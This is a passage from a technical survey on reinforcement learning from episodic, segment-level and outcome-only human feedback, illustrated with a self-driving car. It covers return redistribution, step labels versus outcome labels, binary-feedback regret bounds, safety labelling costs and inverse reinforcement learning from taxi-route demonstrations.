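All these methods also assume that a drive's score is the sum of its step rewards. Suppose a passenger forgives one harsh brake but gives a very low score after the second. No fixed price per brake can represent this. The best policy then has to remember whether the car has already braked harshly, and *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the best policy may depend on history whenever the reward depends on the whole trajectory. Adding the number of harsh brakes so far to the state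 would solve this particular case. (A single good-or-bad verdict, which Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, breaks the assumption in another way, which the next section takes up.)

The learner must also see which states and actions produced each score. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example of learning without this information. The example works like a combination lock. At each step, one action keeps the agent on the right path, and every other action moves it permanently onto a dead-end path. The agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The chance of a 1 is slightly above one half if every action was right, and exactly one half otherwise.

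With five actions and ten steps, the lock has 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. An agent that observes only the final reward must test whole combinations, because the reward doesn't distinguish nine correct actions from none. An agent that also observes its trajectory can tell at which step it left the path. It can find the first nine correct actions in fewer than 50 episodes, which leaves only five final actions to compare. Without the trajectory, regret must grow at least with √(Aᴴ), even though the example has only two states at each step. Zhuo and colleagues' algorithm has regret of roughly (Ak)ᴴ√T, where k is the number of states at each step and T is the number of episodes.

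They do better on problems where the state can move in only one direction, such as setting a price for each customer with k items left to sell. The exponent is then k instead of H.

For someone running robots, logs cost much less than scores, but a score may be almost worthless without its log. A log that omits what the rater reacted to can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If a passenger marks a drive down because the car frightened a cyclist whom the sensors missed, least squares will attribute the low score to something else.

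### Policy gradients on the total

A neural network that drives from camera images never sees exactly the same state twice, so it cannot keep a table of visit counts. The simplest alternative skips the step rewards and adjusts the policy directly. REINFORCE, which an earlier section introduced, estimates the direction of improvement from one drive as

(G − b) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s), summed over the steps of the drive

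Each term of the sum is the change in the network's weights that would make one of the chosen actions more likely. The baseline b is usually the average score. If drives score 5,400 on average with a standard deviation of 20, subtracting the average cuts the variance of the estimate roughly 70,000-fold without changing its expected direction.

The remaining noise still grows with the horizon, because the rewards from all the other steps make each action's effect harder to estimate. When step rewards vary independently and equally, a learner given only the total needs H times as many drives to estimate an action's immediate effect as precisely as one given that action's own reward. Step rewards also let an algorithm exclude the rewards that came before an action, which the action cannot have affected. An algorithm given only the total cannot remove those earlier rewards.

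Efroni and colleagues also point out that the number of episodes policy gradients need can grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find. They conjecture that adding an exploration bonus would fix this, but they don't prove it.

### Spreading the score over the steps

Return redistribution brings back step rewards by training a network to divide up the total. Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RUDDER, in 2018. It works in four stages:

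1. Collect complete episodes and their scores.
2. Train a recurrent network, which reads an episode one step at a time and remembers what it has read, to predict the final score after every step.
3. Give each step a reward equal to the change in the prediction at that step.
4. Train the policy on these rewards.

Suppose the network predicts a score of 5,600 for our ten-minute drive until the car takes the wrong lane at minute two, when the prediction falls to 5,100. The wrong choice immediately receives a reward of −500. The remaining eight minutes of good driving receive almost no reward, because the prediction of 5,100 already accounted for them.

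These rewards add up to the final prediction, because every prediction except the last cancels out. RUDDER then spreads any gap between the final prediction and the true score across them, so the sum equals the original return. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the best policy stays the best. A network that assigns credit badly only slows learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reported large gains over standard methods on artificial tasks with long delays and on the Atari game Bowling, where points arrive well after the throw.

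A network can also solve the least-squares problem directly, by predicting a reward for each step and adjusting until the predictions add up to the score. On a long drive of 6,000 steps, each adjustment would require 6,000 predictions. Zhizhou Ren and colleagues' 2021 method, randomised return decomposition, predicts rewards for only a random sample of steps and scales up their sum. If it samples 60 steps from this drive, it multiplies their sum by 100 before comparing it with the score.

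This saves a lot of computation but introduces a bias. If the method samples five steps from each of the original pair of ten-step drives, the true rewards of 1 for a smooth step and −3 for a harsh brake give the drive with two harsh brakes a doubled sum of 10, 2 or −6, depending on how many brakes the sample contains. These sums have the correct average of 2, but their squared error averages 28. Giving every step the same reward avoids this sampling error, so the method favours rewards that vary little. On these two drives it would learn rewards of about 0.49 for a smooth step and −0.12 for a harsh brake. Collecting more of the same drives would not remove the bias, although sampling more steps from each would reduce it.

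Ren and colleagues obtained good results on simulated walking robots that received their score only at the end of each episode, but those tasks reward fairly steady behaviour. A designer who cares about a few rare, damaging actions has more reason to worry about the smoothing.

### Predicting the final success

A third method trains a value function, a network that predicts from the current state how an episode will end. With success labels, this can be a simple classifier, trained with the label 1 for every state in a successful episode and 0 for every state in a failed one. When similar states occur in both successful and failed drives, the network learns an intermediate probability for them. The 0 labels on nine excellent minutes of a failed drive are therefore less misleading than they first appear.

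Suppose the estimated chance of arriving on time is 90% before the car picks the wrong lane and 30% afterwards. The 60-point drop shows where the drive went wrong, although nobody labelled that moment. The estimate describes the policy that collected the data, so it can become misleading as the policy improves, and the learner has to retrain it on new episodes.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used this approach on real robots in π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model it described in November 2025. The model takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step, then 0 if the attempt succeeds or a large penalty if it fails. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took, and the value function learns to predict how many steps remain.

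The value function then scores stretches of behaviour. If it predicts 400 steps remaining and, 50 steps later, predicts 300, the robot has made 100 steps of progress in 50, so that stretch has an advantage of +50. If the prediction had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −70. The training program uses the advantage to label each stretch positive or negative, then trains the policy on both good and bad behaviour, with the label as an extra input. At run time, the policy always receives the positive label. Training the policy this way avoids the noisy policy gradients described above.

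π∗0.6 did not learn from success labels alone. It started from a large collection of human demonstrations, and on some tasks people took over when the robot was failing. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts and no corrections, so it is a cleaner test of what outcome labels can do.

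Physical Intelligence reported that the method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In another test, a folded shirt counted as a success only if its collar faced up, and the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts. If each verdict took five seconds, labelling those 1,200 attempts would take 100 minutes. The company ran the tests itself. The tasks also last minutes and end in a result that a person can judge at a glance, which is less true of driving.

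### Whether step labels are worth their price

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels are statistically almost as good as step labels. They consider a fixed set of N recorded episodes, each with its total reward. The learner fits a reward function to the totals by least squares, fills in the missing step rewards, and gives the completed data to any algorithm that requires them. For any policy, the error in its predicted return is at most of order

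H^(3/2) √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps and state-action pairs, of how often the new policy visits a pair to how often it appears in the recorded data.

C compares single steps, whereas earlier analyses compared whole trajectories. Suppose that at each step the recorded policy chose between two actions with equal probability, that the choice did not affect the next state, and that the new policy always takes the first action. The ratio is then 2 for a single step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for a ten-step trajectory, and the trajectory ratio doubles with every further step.

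Jia and colleagues show that errors in the fitted rewards cannot easily cancel out across many drives, with the first half of each drive scored too high and the second half too low. If many drives cross the same bridge at minute five, good and bad first halves are each followed by both good and bad second halves. The errors can cancel on all of these drives only if every route to the bridge has nearly the same error, and a constant error does not affect which route looks better.

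The result depends on several conditions:

- The recorded data must cover what the new policy will do. This rules out the earlier failure, because a car that always brakes at the same places provides no data about driving through them smoothly. The basic version requires coverage of every policy under consideration, though a more cautious algorithm needs it only for the best one.
- The true reward must be a sum of step rewards and must be among the functions that the learner considers.
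- The total must be exact, which human scores rarely are.
- Different trajectories must pass through the same states. In a language model, the state is usually all the text so far, so each state belongs to only one trajectory and the advantage of comparing single steps disappears. Jia and colleagues mention robotics as a better fit.

"Almost as good" also allows for factors that grow as a power of H. To keep the error in the formula constant, N must grow with H³, so going from a ten-step task to our drive of 6,000 steps multiplies the required number of episodes by 216 million. The number actually needed may be much lower, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether these factors can be removed. Under their conditions, they have ruled out an exponential penalty for using totals. A designer with 500 scored drives still cannot conclude that step labels would be a waste of money.

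They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward. An advantage is the difference between the expected result of an action and that of the policy's usual behaviour. If turning left at a junction leads to success 90% of the time and the policy usually succeeds 75% of the time from there, turning left has an advantage of 0.15. Maximising the sum of these advantages gives the same best policy as maximising the original return. Using the chance of success as the step reward can lead to a worse policy, because it counts the same eventual success at every step. Estimating advantages accurately requires restarting from many intermediate states to see how each attempt ends, which is easy in a simulator but slow with a real car.

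The best-known evidence for step labels comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models to pick the best of 500 solutions written by a language model. Reward models trained on step labels clearly beat those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because language models generally do not meet their condition on shared states. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to judge whether a solution or a task attempt had succeeded, and rewarded them only for the final verdict. The models also got better at checking individual steps, so some of the benefit of step labels may be available without paying for them.

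Lightman and colleagues also compared outcome labels from checking the final answer with labels from a large reward model that judged whether the solution was correct. The reward model's labels worked noticeably better, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Success labels for robots have the same weakness as final-answer checks. If a robot drags a shirt across a dirty table before folding it neatly, the episode still counts as a success, and the robot will learn to repeat the dragging unless someone changes the definition of success.

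## How often to ask for a score, and about which behaviour

A rater needs little extra time to give twenty scores for a ten-minute drive instead of one, but the usefulness of the extra scores depends on what kind of score the rater gives. Du and colleagues analysed a learner that divides each episode of H steps into m equal segments and receives one signal per segment. Setting m = 1 gives the single score of the previous section, and setting m = H gives the per-step reward of standard reinforcement learning.

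They found that a larger m barely reduces regret if each signal is the segment's total reward (sum feedback). If each signal is only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down (binary feedback), a larger m can determine whether the agent learns at all.

### Why more totals barely help

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the reward at each step contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the episode's total then has a standard deviation of √100 = 10. If the rater scores 25 segments of four steps instead, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 2. But finding which policy has the higher total requires adding up the 25 scores, and the noise in that sum again has a standard deviation of √(25 × 4) = 10.

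The same cancellation appears in Du and colleagues' proofs. When the learner knows the dynamics, they bound its regret by SA√(HK), up to a logarithmic factor, for every m. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAHK), whatever m is. If the learner must also learn the dynamics, the upper bound is higher, but m still has almost no effect on it.

This result assumes that the learner can choose its drives, and that some mixture of policies would reveal every step reward. Both assumptions may fail for a fixed set of recordings, and then segment totals can help a great deal. In the previous section, drives with four smooth steps for every harsh brake could not show how much each was worth. Suppose one such drive has five smooth steps in its first half, and three smooth steps and two harsh brakes in its second. If the passenger scores the halves 5 and −3, then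 5x = 5 and 3x + 2y = −3, where x is the value of a smooth step and y the value of a harsh brake. The learner can therefore work out from a single drive that x = 1 and y = −3.

### Why more thumbs help so much

With binary feedback, the model is that a segment with total reward x gets a thumbs-up with probability

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It gives 50% for a total of 0, 88% for 2 and 99.995% for 10, and above 10 it is almost flat.

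If two policies earn rewards of 40 and 30, spread evenly over 100 steps, a rater who judges whole episodes will approve of both almost every time. The worse policy will get a thumbs-down about once in ten trillion episodes. If the rater instead judges 25 equal segments per episode, the policies earn 1.6 and 1.2 per segment and get a thumbs-up 83% and 77% of the time. The better policy then gets one or two more thumbs-ups per episode, a difference a learner can detect.

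If every step is worth between −r_max and r_max, the largest possible segment total is H·r_max/m. The flatness of the curve at that total puts a factor of exp(H·r_max/2m) into the regret bound. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with almost the same exponent, so no algorithm can avoid the factor in the worst case. A later lower bound by Liu and colleagues multiplies it by √m, because every thumb is a fresh coin toss however short the segment. For H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the factors are:

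| Segments (m) | Steps in each | Largest segment total | exp(H·r_max/2m) | Multiplied by √m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 148 | 332 |
| 25 | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

The factor of 72 billion matters for how long learning takes. One learner can't lose that many times as much as another, because a policy here can fall short of the best by at most 100 per episode. If an algorithm's regret matched the last column exactly, it would need about 600 times as many episodes with 5 segments as with 25 to reach the same average loss. Using more than 25 segments gains very little.

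The table compares equal numbers of episodes, but a designer may care more about the number of labels. Suppose every step is worth 0.5 and the learner has to estimate that worth. The information in one thumb on L steps is then L²μ′(0.5L), where μ′ is the slope of the curve. This is highest at about five steps, where a thumb carries seven times as much information as a thumb on one step and almost a hundred times as much as a thumb on twenty. At five steps, the rater gives a thumbs-down about once in 13 segments. If segments of good behaviour never get a thumbs-down in a pilot study, they are probably too long.

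### Experiments on very small problems

Du and colleagues tested binary feedback on a problem with nine states and five actions. Apart from the starting state, half the states are worth 0.5 and half are worth −0.5. One action leads to a good state 90% of the time, and the other four do so 10% of the time. Each run had 30,000 episodes of 100 steps, and the team averaged 20 runs for each of nine values of m. Regret fell rapidly as m increased.

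A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down per episode fails here because early successes are too rare. A random policy reaches a bad state 74% of the time and earns about −24 per episode. Under the sigmoid model, it would get a thumbs-up in fewer than one episode in 400,000. If the episode is split into 20 segments and each is scored separately, about 27% of the segments get a thumbs-up, which gives the learner successes to learn from as soon as training starts.

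The test of sum feedback was smaller still, with three states, five actions and 1,000 episodes, because the algorithms are slow to run. Regret stayed nearly level for small m and dropped slightly for large m. The published version of one algorithm, E-LinUCB, starts with at least 1,500 exploratory episodes on a problem of this size, so the team presumably shortened that phase.

Neither test involved a person. A program generated the noise in the totals and the thumbs from the formulas the theory assumes, so the experiments support the mathematics but provide no evidence that human raters follow those formulas.

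Liu and colleagues extended both results to the linear model of the previous section, where the learner estimates feature weights instead of a reward for every state-action pair. Their main experiments used 30 states, six actions, 24 steps and 20,000 episodes. Regret again fell substantially as m increased under binary feedback, and varied only slightly under sum feedback.

The exponential factor cannot fully explain the binary result. With r_max = 0.1, the total reward for an episode is at most 2.4, and the sigmoid still has a useful slope there. The factor falls only from 3.3 to about 1.05 as m goes from 1 to 24, while √m rises from 1 to 4.9. Another possible cause is the random noise that the algorithm adds to its reward estimates to explore. This noise is generally larger for longer segments, so the algorithm may explore more than it needs to when m is small.

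### Where to divide a drive

Raters might prefer segments that follow the manoeuvres of a drive. For example, Du and colleagues suggest that a rater could separately judge passing through an intersection, reversing and parking, although they analyse only segments of equal length. Liu and colleagues let the algorithm choose the segment boundaries after each drive, before it sees any ratings.

In their bound, the regret grows with the square root of a sum to which each segment of ℓ steps contributes roughly exp(ℓ·r_max). One long segment can therefore outweigh all the others. With H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, five segments of 20 steps give a sum of about 110,000. Four segments of 15 steps and one of 40 give about 485 million, which makes this part of the bound 66 times as large. For a given number of segments, this part is smallest when they are all the same length.

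The finding holds within the standard method of analysis, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from unequal segments. Their bound also assumes the same maximum reward for every step. Thirty seconds at a red light therefore counts as much as thirty seconds of merging, though a rater's opinion of the wait will hardly vary. One alternative is to use longer segments for uneventful stretches and shorter ones for difficult manoeuvres, so that their total rewards are about equal. The shape of the sigmoid suggests this might help, but neither group tested it.

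### One verdict and two possible goals

Chatterji and colleagues had already studied the case of one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per episode. Their regret bound contains √κ, where κ measures how flat the sigmoid can get. If B is the largest possible total, κ can be as large as about exp(B), so √κ is the same exponential factor as in the first row of the table above.

The two analyses give the learner different goals, which can require different driving. Du and colleagues treat the thumb rating as a noisy measurement of the total reward and look for the policy with the highest expected total, while Chatterji and colleagues look for the policy most likely to get a thumbs-up.

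Suppose a car near the end of its trip can play safe, which changes nothing, or attempt a risky overtake. The overtake adds 3 to the total with probability 40% and subtracts 3 otherwise, so on average it loses 0.6. These are the chances of a thumbs-up:

| Total before the decision | Play safe | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 20% |
| +3 | 95% | 70% |

A car that maximises approval will overtake after a bad start and drive cautiously after a good one, even if the road ahead is identical, so its best policy depends on the history of the drive. A car that maximises the expected total reward never overtakes. Taking risks after a bad start may be right for a task with a real threshold, such as delivering an organ before it spoils, but it is a fault if the thumbs-up or thumbs-down is only a convenient way of asking about quality.

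Policies that depend on history are also harder to compute. The first algorithm by Chatterji and colleagues has regret that grows as √N over N episodes, but choosing its next policy may be intractable. Their second is efficient under extra assumptions, but its regret grows as N^(2/3). It follows an exploratory policy with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t, which is still 10% at episode 1,000. Du and colleagues' algorithm is efficient and keeps the √N rate, but the algorithms have different goals, so they can't be compared directly.

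### Dividing up a bag's score

In 2024, Yuting Tang and colleagues introduced a very similar setting, called reinforcement learning from bagged reward, where a bag is a stretch of steps with one score. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to work with such scores. According to Du and colleagues, that work is mostly empirical and does not prove how the number of bags affects learning.

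A network of this kind replaces the least-squares estimate of the previous section when the states are too varied to count. *EBaReT* (2025), a system that bids automatically for advertising space, shows one way to divide the score. A separate network gives each step a mark d for how much it resembles expert behaviour, and the step's share of the bag's total is

exp(d/β) / Σ exp(d/β), summed over the steps in the bag

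Suppose a bag of three steps has a score of 6, the marks are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 0.4. The steps then receive about 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5. A larger β makes the shares more equal.

In advertising, the rewards are customer responses, which cannot be negative. Applying the formula unchanged to driving, where rewards can be negative, would be a mistake. If a bag contains a near miss and scores −6, the step that most resembles expert driving receives −4.0, while the step that least resembles it receives only −0.5. A designer would have to reverse the marks for negative bags or handle penalties separately.

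### What a rater's thumb measures

The sigmoid model assumes that a rater responds to the total reward of a segment, so a longer stretch of equally good driving is more likely to get a thumbs-up. A rater may instead judge the average quality, or look for anything that went wrong. Suppose 95% of 30-second segments get a thumbs-up, and the segments of a drive are all of similar quality. The three habits imply very different results for whole ten-minute drives:

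| What the rater judges | Whole drives with a thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The total | Practically all |
| The average quality | About 95% |
| Whether anything went wrong (independently in each segment) | 36% |

A designer can distinguish these habits by running a small pilot in which raters judge some drives whole and others in segments, then comparing the shares. The designer can also tell raters which rule to apply.

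If thumbs-up ratings do depend on the total reward, the 95% approval rate in the same data corresponds to a segment total of about 3, or 0.01 per step at ten decisions a second. The total for the whole drive is then 60. The exponential factor is about 4.5 if the rater scores each of the twenty segments, and about ten trillion if the rater gives one verdict on the whole drive, so twenty scores are well worth the rater's extra 95 seconds.

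Dividing all the rewards by 100 would not remove the factor, because the rater's consistency fixes the scale. In this model, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a thumbs-up by e, about 2.7. A more consistent rater has a curve that is steeper in the middle and flatter elsewhere. In the extreme case, a rater who approves every drive with a positive total and no others gives no information about how good an approved drive was.

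People may also compare a drive with what they are used to. Their rating then depends on the total minus some norm. This difference stays closer to zero, where the curve is steep, so a single thumb is much more informative. But raters' standards change over time. If the norm rises as the car improves, a learner that fits one fixed curve to old and new thumbs may wrongly estimate that the driving has got worse.

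### Whether longer segments are harder to score

The result for totals depends on an equally specific assumption about error. If every step adds its own independent noise, a rater's error grows with the square root of the segment's length. Real errors may grow faster or not at all. Suppose a rater's score for our whole drive has a standard error of 60, and consider three ways that the error might depend on length:

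| Error in a score | Each of 20 segment scores | Sum of the 20 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square root of length | 13.4 | 60 |
| Is the same for any length | 60 | 268 |
| Grows in proportion to length | 3 | 13.4 |

The first row is the only one in which the number of segments hardly matters. The second might apply if the rater times how long the car tailgated and is always off by about half a second, in which case more segments make the total less accurate. The third would apply to a rater who rounds to a ten-point scale. One point on that scale represents twenty times as much for a drive as for a segment, so twenty scores are much better than one.

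All three rows assume that errors in different segments are independent. If a strict rater takes 10 off every segment, the errors add up to 200 instead of cancelling. To find out which row is closest, a designer can have several raters score the same clips at two lengths, subtract each rater's average, and compare the remaining spread.

### When a score is worth paying for

So far every drive has had the same number of labels, but a learner can also decide when to ask for one. David Krueger, Jan Leike and colleagues studied this in 2016 as active reinforcement learning, where the agent always earns its reward but loses a fixed amount c each time it asks to see it.

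Suppose a car can merge in its usual way, worth 5, or in a new way that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Trying the new way once costs nothing on average, but learning its score costs c. With N merges left, the car can use the better method for the remaining N − 1, which gains an average of 0.5 each time. The score is therefore worth buying if

c < (N − 1) / 2

The score is worth 50 when the car has 101 merges left, but nothing just before the last merge. This favours asking early, as long as the task and the rater's standards stay the same.

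Real problems have noisy scores and many alternatives, and exactly how much a score is worth quickly becomes too hard to compute. Krueger and colleagues found this even for problems without states, and so turned to approximate rules. A designer can also limit in advance how often the learner asks for a score. Chatterji and colleagues mention an analysis by Efroni and others showing that learning is still possible when the learner can query the reward only a limited number of times per episode.

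The monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues are more general. A monitor, such as the button in their corridor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and can have its own state and penalties. If the monitor is a passenger who cannot answer when asleep, the car might have to plan ahead, for example by trying an unfamiliar manoeuvre while the passenger is awake.

### Asking about unfamiliar drives

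A simple rule is to ask for labels only when the controller does something new. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) uses this rule to learn which states are unsafe. The designer supplies an ordinary reward, such as progress, and a limit on how much unsafe behaviour is acceptable. The evaluator marks each segment of an episode as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and the team expects this criterion to produce more consistent answers than asking for an overall impression.

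If p is the estimated probability that a step is safe, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of its p values. Over 1,000 steps at 99% each, the product is about 0.004%, and training on such small numbers is unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every state the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual states. In effect, the classifier learns the share

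p(s, a) = (appearances in safe segments) / (all appearances)

and treats a state-action pair as unsafe if the share is below one half. A truly unsafe pair appears only in unsafe segments, so with enough correct labels the classifier will always catch it. A safe pair can still get a bad name. If the car approaches a junction normally 500 times, and 300 of those segments go on to contain a near miss, the classifier will mark the normal approach as unsafe too. The resulting policy is too cautious, and only labels for single steps are certain to remove the error.

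An episode goes to the evaluator if it contains enough new states. To check whether a state is new, a program multiplies the list of numbers describing it by a random matrix and keeps only the signs, which gives a short code that similar states tend to share. The state counts as new if its code has not appeared in earlier feedback. As training continues, fewer episodes qualify, so queries become less frequent without a schedule.

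In one comparison, this rule used scores for an average of 1,950 episodes and led to better results than four alternatives that could use up to 2,000. Each alternative chose episodes either at random or by the classifier's uncertainty, and either spread the requests evenly or concentrated them early. Among these, choosing by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random, and early requests worked better than evenly spread ones. Each method was run only three times.

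### What the driving labels would have cost

Chirra and colleagues also tested the method in a simple driving simulator. The learned policies were about as safe as those trained with the true safety rule, and much safer than those trained on the ordinary reward alone. These are the average numbers of episodes the method sent for labelling, each with 100 steps:

| Driving scenario | Episodes queried | Labels | Hours at 5 seconds per label |
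|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road | 6,242 | 624,000 | 867 |
| Overtaking on a two-lane road | 2,912 | 291,000 | 404 |
| Changing lanes | 3,511 | 351,000 | 488 |

The driving tests needed so many labels because they used segments of one step. An untrained policy drove so badly that longer segments would all have been unsafe, and the classifier could not have learned anything from them. At 20 dollars an hour, the labels would cost between about 8,000 and 17,000 dollars per scenario. In the tests, a script used the true rule to label the segments without mistakes, and the team lists trials with real people as future work.

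Whole-episode labels worked on some simpler tasks, including one where a simulated robot had to circle a point without crossing a boundary. Training used about 890 labels, which would take a person 74 minutes to give, plus viewing time. The robot broke the safety rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run with the true rule, and earned about 20% less reward. On a task with small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly, longer segments made the classifier much too cautious, and performance dropped sharply.

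Driving could require less labelling if training started from a policy that already drives reasonably well, perhaps one trained on recordings of people. Longer segments would then receive a mixture of safe and unsafe labels from the start. Labels can also be reused across robots. Chirra and colleagues used the safety classifier from one simulated robot to train another with a different body, without any new labels. The second robot stayed about as safe as it did with the true rule, but earned somewhat less reward.

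Choosing episodes to label by their novelty can leave some of the classifier's mistakes uncorrected. If the classifier wrongly marks a safe area as dangerous, the policy stays away, so the evaluator never sees a new episode from that area. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop contributed to the excessive caution they saw when the program discarded old labels. Novelty also depends on how the state is described. Their simulator describes each vehicle by its position, heading and speed, so a new code usually means a new traffic situation. With raw camera images, a change in the weather could make every drive look new, and the evaluator would have to label nearly all of them.

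## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A person driving to work makes thousands of decisions about speed, distance and route, and most of them are sound. If the car records the trip, an engineer gets evidence of good driving without paying anyone to score it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used more than 3,000 hours of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who would have been on the road anyway. A rater paid 20 dollars an hour to watch all of that driving once would have cost more than 60,000 dollars.

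Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain such recordings, or demonstrations. This provides the weights that a designer would otherwise set by hand, but someone still has to measure the quantities being weighted, such as minutes, turns or metres to the next car.

### What recordings cost and what they leave out

A GPS receiver and a road map are enough equipment to infer a reward for choosing routes, but preparing the data takes more work. The taxis' position readings were sparse, so a program had to estimate which road segments each taxi had used (map matching). Ziebart and colleagues cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, also removed trips with loops or poor GPS readings, and relied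 on experts with at least five years' experience of curating routing data. A reward for following distance or lane position would also need the cameras, trackers and detailed maps described in an earlier section.

Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes. The taxi data covered over 100,000 miles (about 160,000 km). At the American average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, about one in five data sets of this size would contain a crash. The recordings also rarely show how to recover from an error, because competent drivers seldom drift towards the kerb.

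### Rewards that explain any behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Suppose that an expert always takes the best action, and that the reward depends only on the state. If the expert takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

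where V(s′) is the return the expert would collect from s′ onwards. The task is to find rewards that satisfy this in every state.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, because V is then zero everywhere and both sides are equal. The same reward is also consistent with a driver who goes round in circles. To avoid such degenerate solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. This picks out one reward, but the preference for wide margins comes from the algorithm and isn't evidence of what the driver wanted.

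Some of the ambiguity remains however many trips the drivers record. As an earlier section showed, potential-based shaping adds the same total to every drive from the same starting point. A driver who likes only arriving will therefore behave identically to one who also likes any such shaping reward.

### Matching what the expert does

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the true reward and asked only for a policy as good as the expert's. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the expected return of a policy π is

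w · μ(π)

where w is the list of weights and μ(π) is the average (discounted) total of each feature over a drive. If a policy has the same feature totals as the expert, it has the same return whatever the weights are. Suppose an expert averages two lane changes and 30 seconds of close following per trip, and these are the only features that count. A policy with the same averages is then exactly as good, even if nobody ever learns how bad a lane change is.

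The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to maximise that reward, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the widest margin is negligible. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which takes little compute on a small grid but a lot for anything like real traffic.

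Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, each between 0 and 1, an error tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For five features, a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5,300 drives. It does not include the number of states, so a village and a whole country would require the same number of drives if five features were enough for both.

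Matching averages leaves another ambiguity. If the expert drives at 100 km/h, a controller that flips a coin before each trip to choose between 80 and 120 has the same average speed. The two are equally good under a reward that is linear in speed. A passenger who dislikes 120 would prefer the expert, so the list of features was too short.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues resolved this by choosing, among all the distributions over routes that match the demonstrated averages, the one with the highest entropy. This is the distribution that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. It has a simple form. If f(ζ) lists the features of a route ζ and θ lists their weights, then

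P(ζ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route e times as likely. The model therefore allows for drivers who usually pick a good route and occasionally pick a worse one, whereas the inequality above requires them to be right every time.

The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The direction in which to change the weights is

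∇L = (average features of the demonstrated routes) − (average features the model expects)

If recorded drivers make fewer turns than the model predicts, the weight on turns falls. Learning stops when the recorded and predicted averages match. When each action has only one possible result, as on a road map, the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally best.

### Two junctions and two weights

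Suppose drivers can stay on the main road or take a shortcut that saves 5 minutes but includes a difficult turn across traffic, and they take the shortcut 73% of the time. Let a be the reward per minute saved and b the reward for making the turn. With only two routes, the model becomes the sigmoid of the last section:

P(shortcut) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5a + b))

This equals 73% when 5a + b = 1. That is one equation in two unknowns, so drivers with very different weights would fit it. The table shows what four pairs of weights predict for another shortcut, which saves 10 minutes but has four difficult turns.

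| Reward per minute saved | Reward per turn | First shortcut | Shortcut with four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | −4 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 0.67 | −2.33 | 73% | 6.5% |

The second row describes people who don't care about time and enjoy difficult turns. More recordings at the same junction would not rule out this description, because they would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

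A second junction provides the other equation needed to find a and b. If a turn there saves only 2 minutes and drivers take it 27% of the time, then 2a + b = −1. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 3a = 2, so a is about 0.67 and b about −2.33, as in the last row of the table. To these drivers, a difficult turn is as bad as losing 3.5 minutes.

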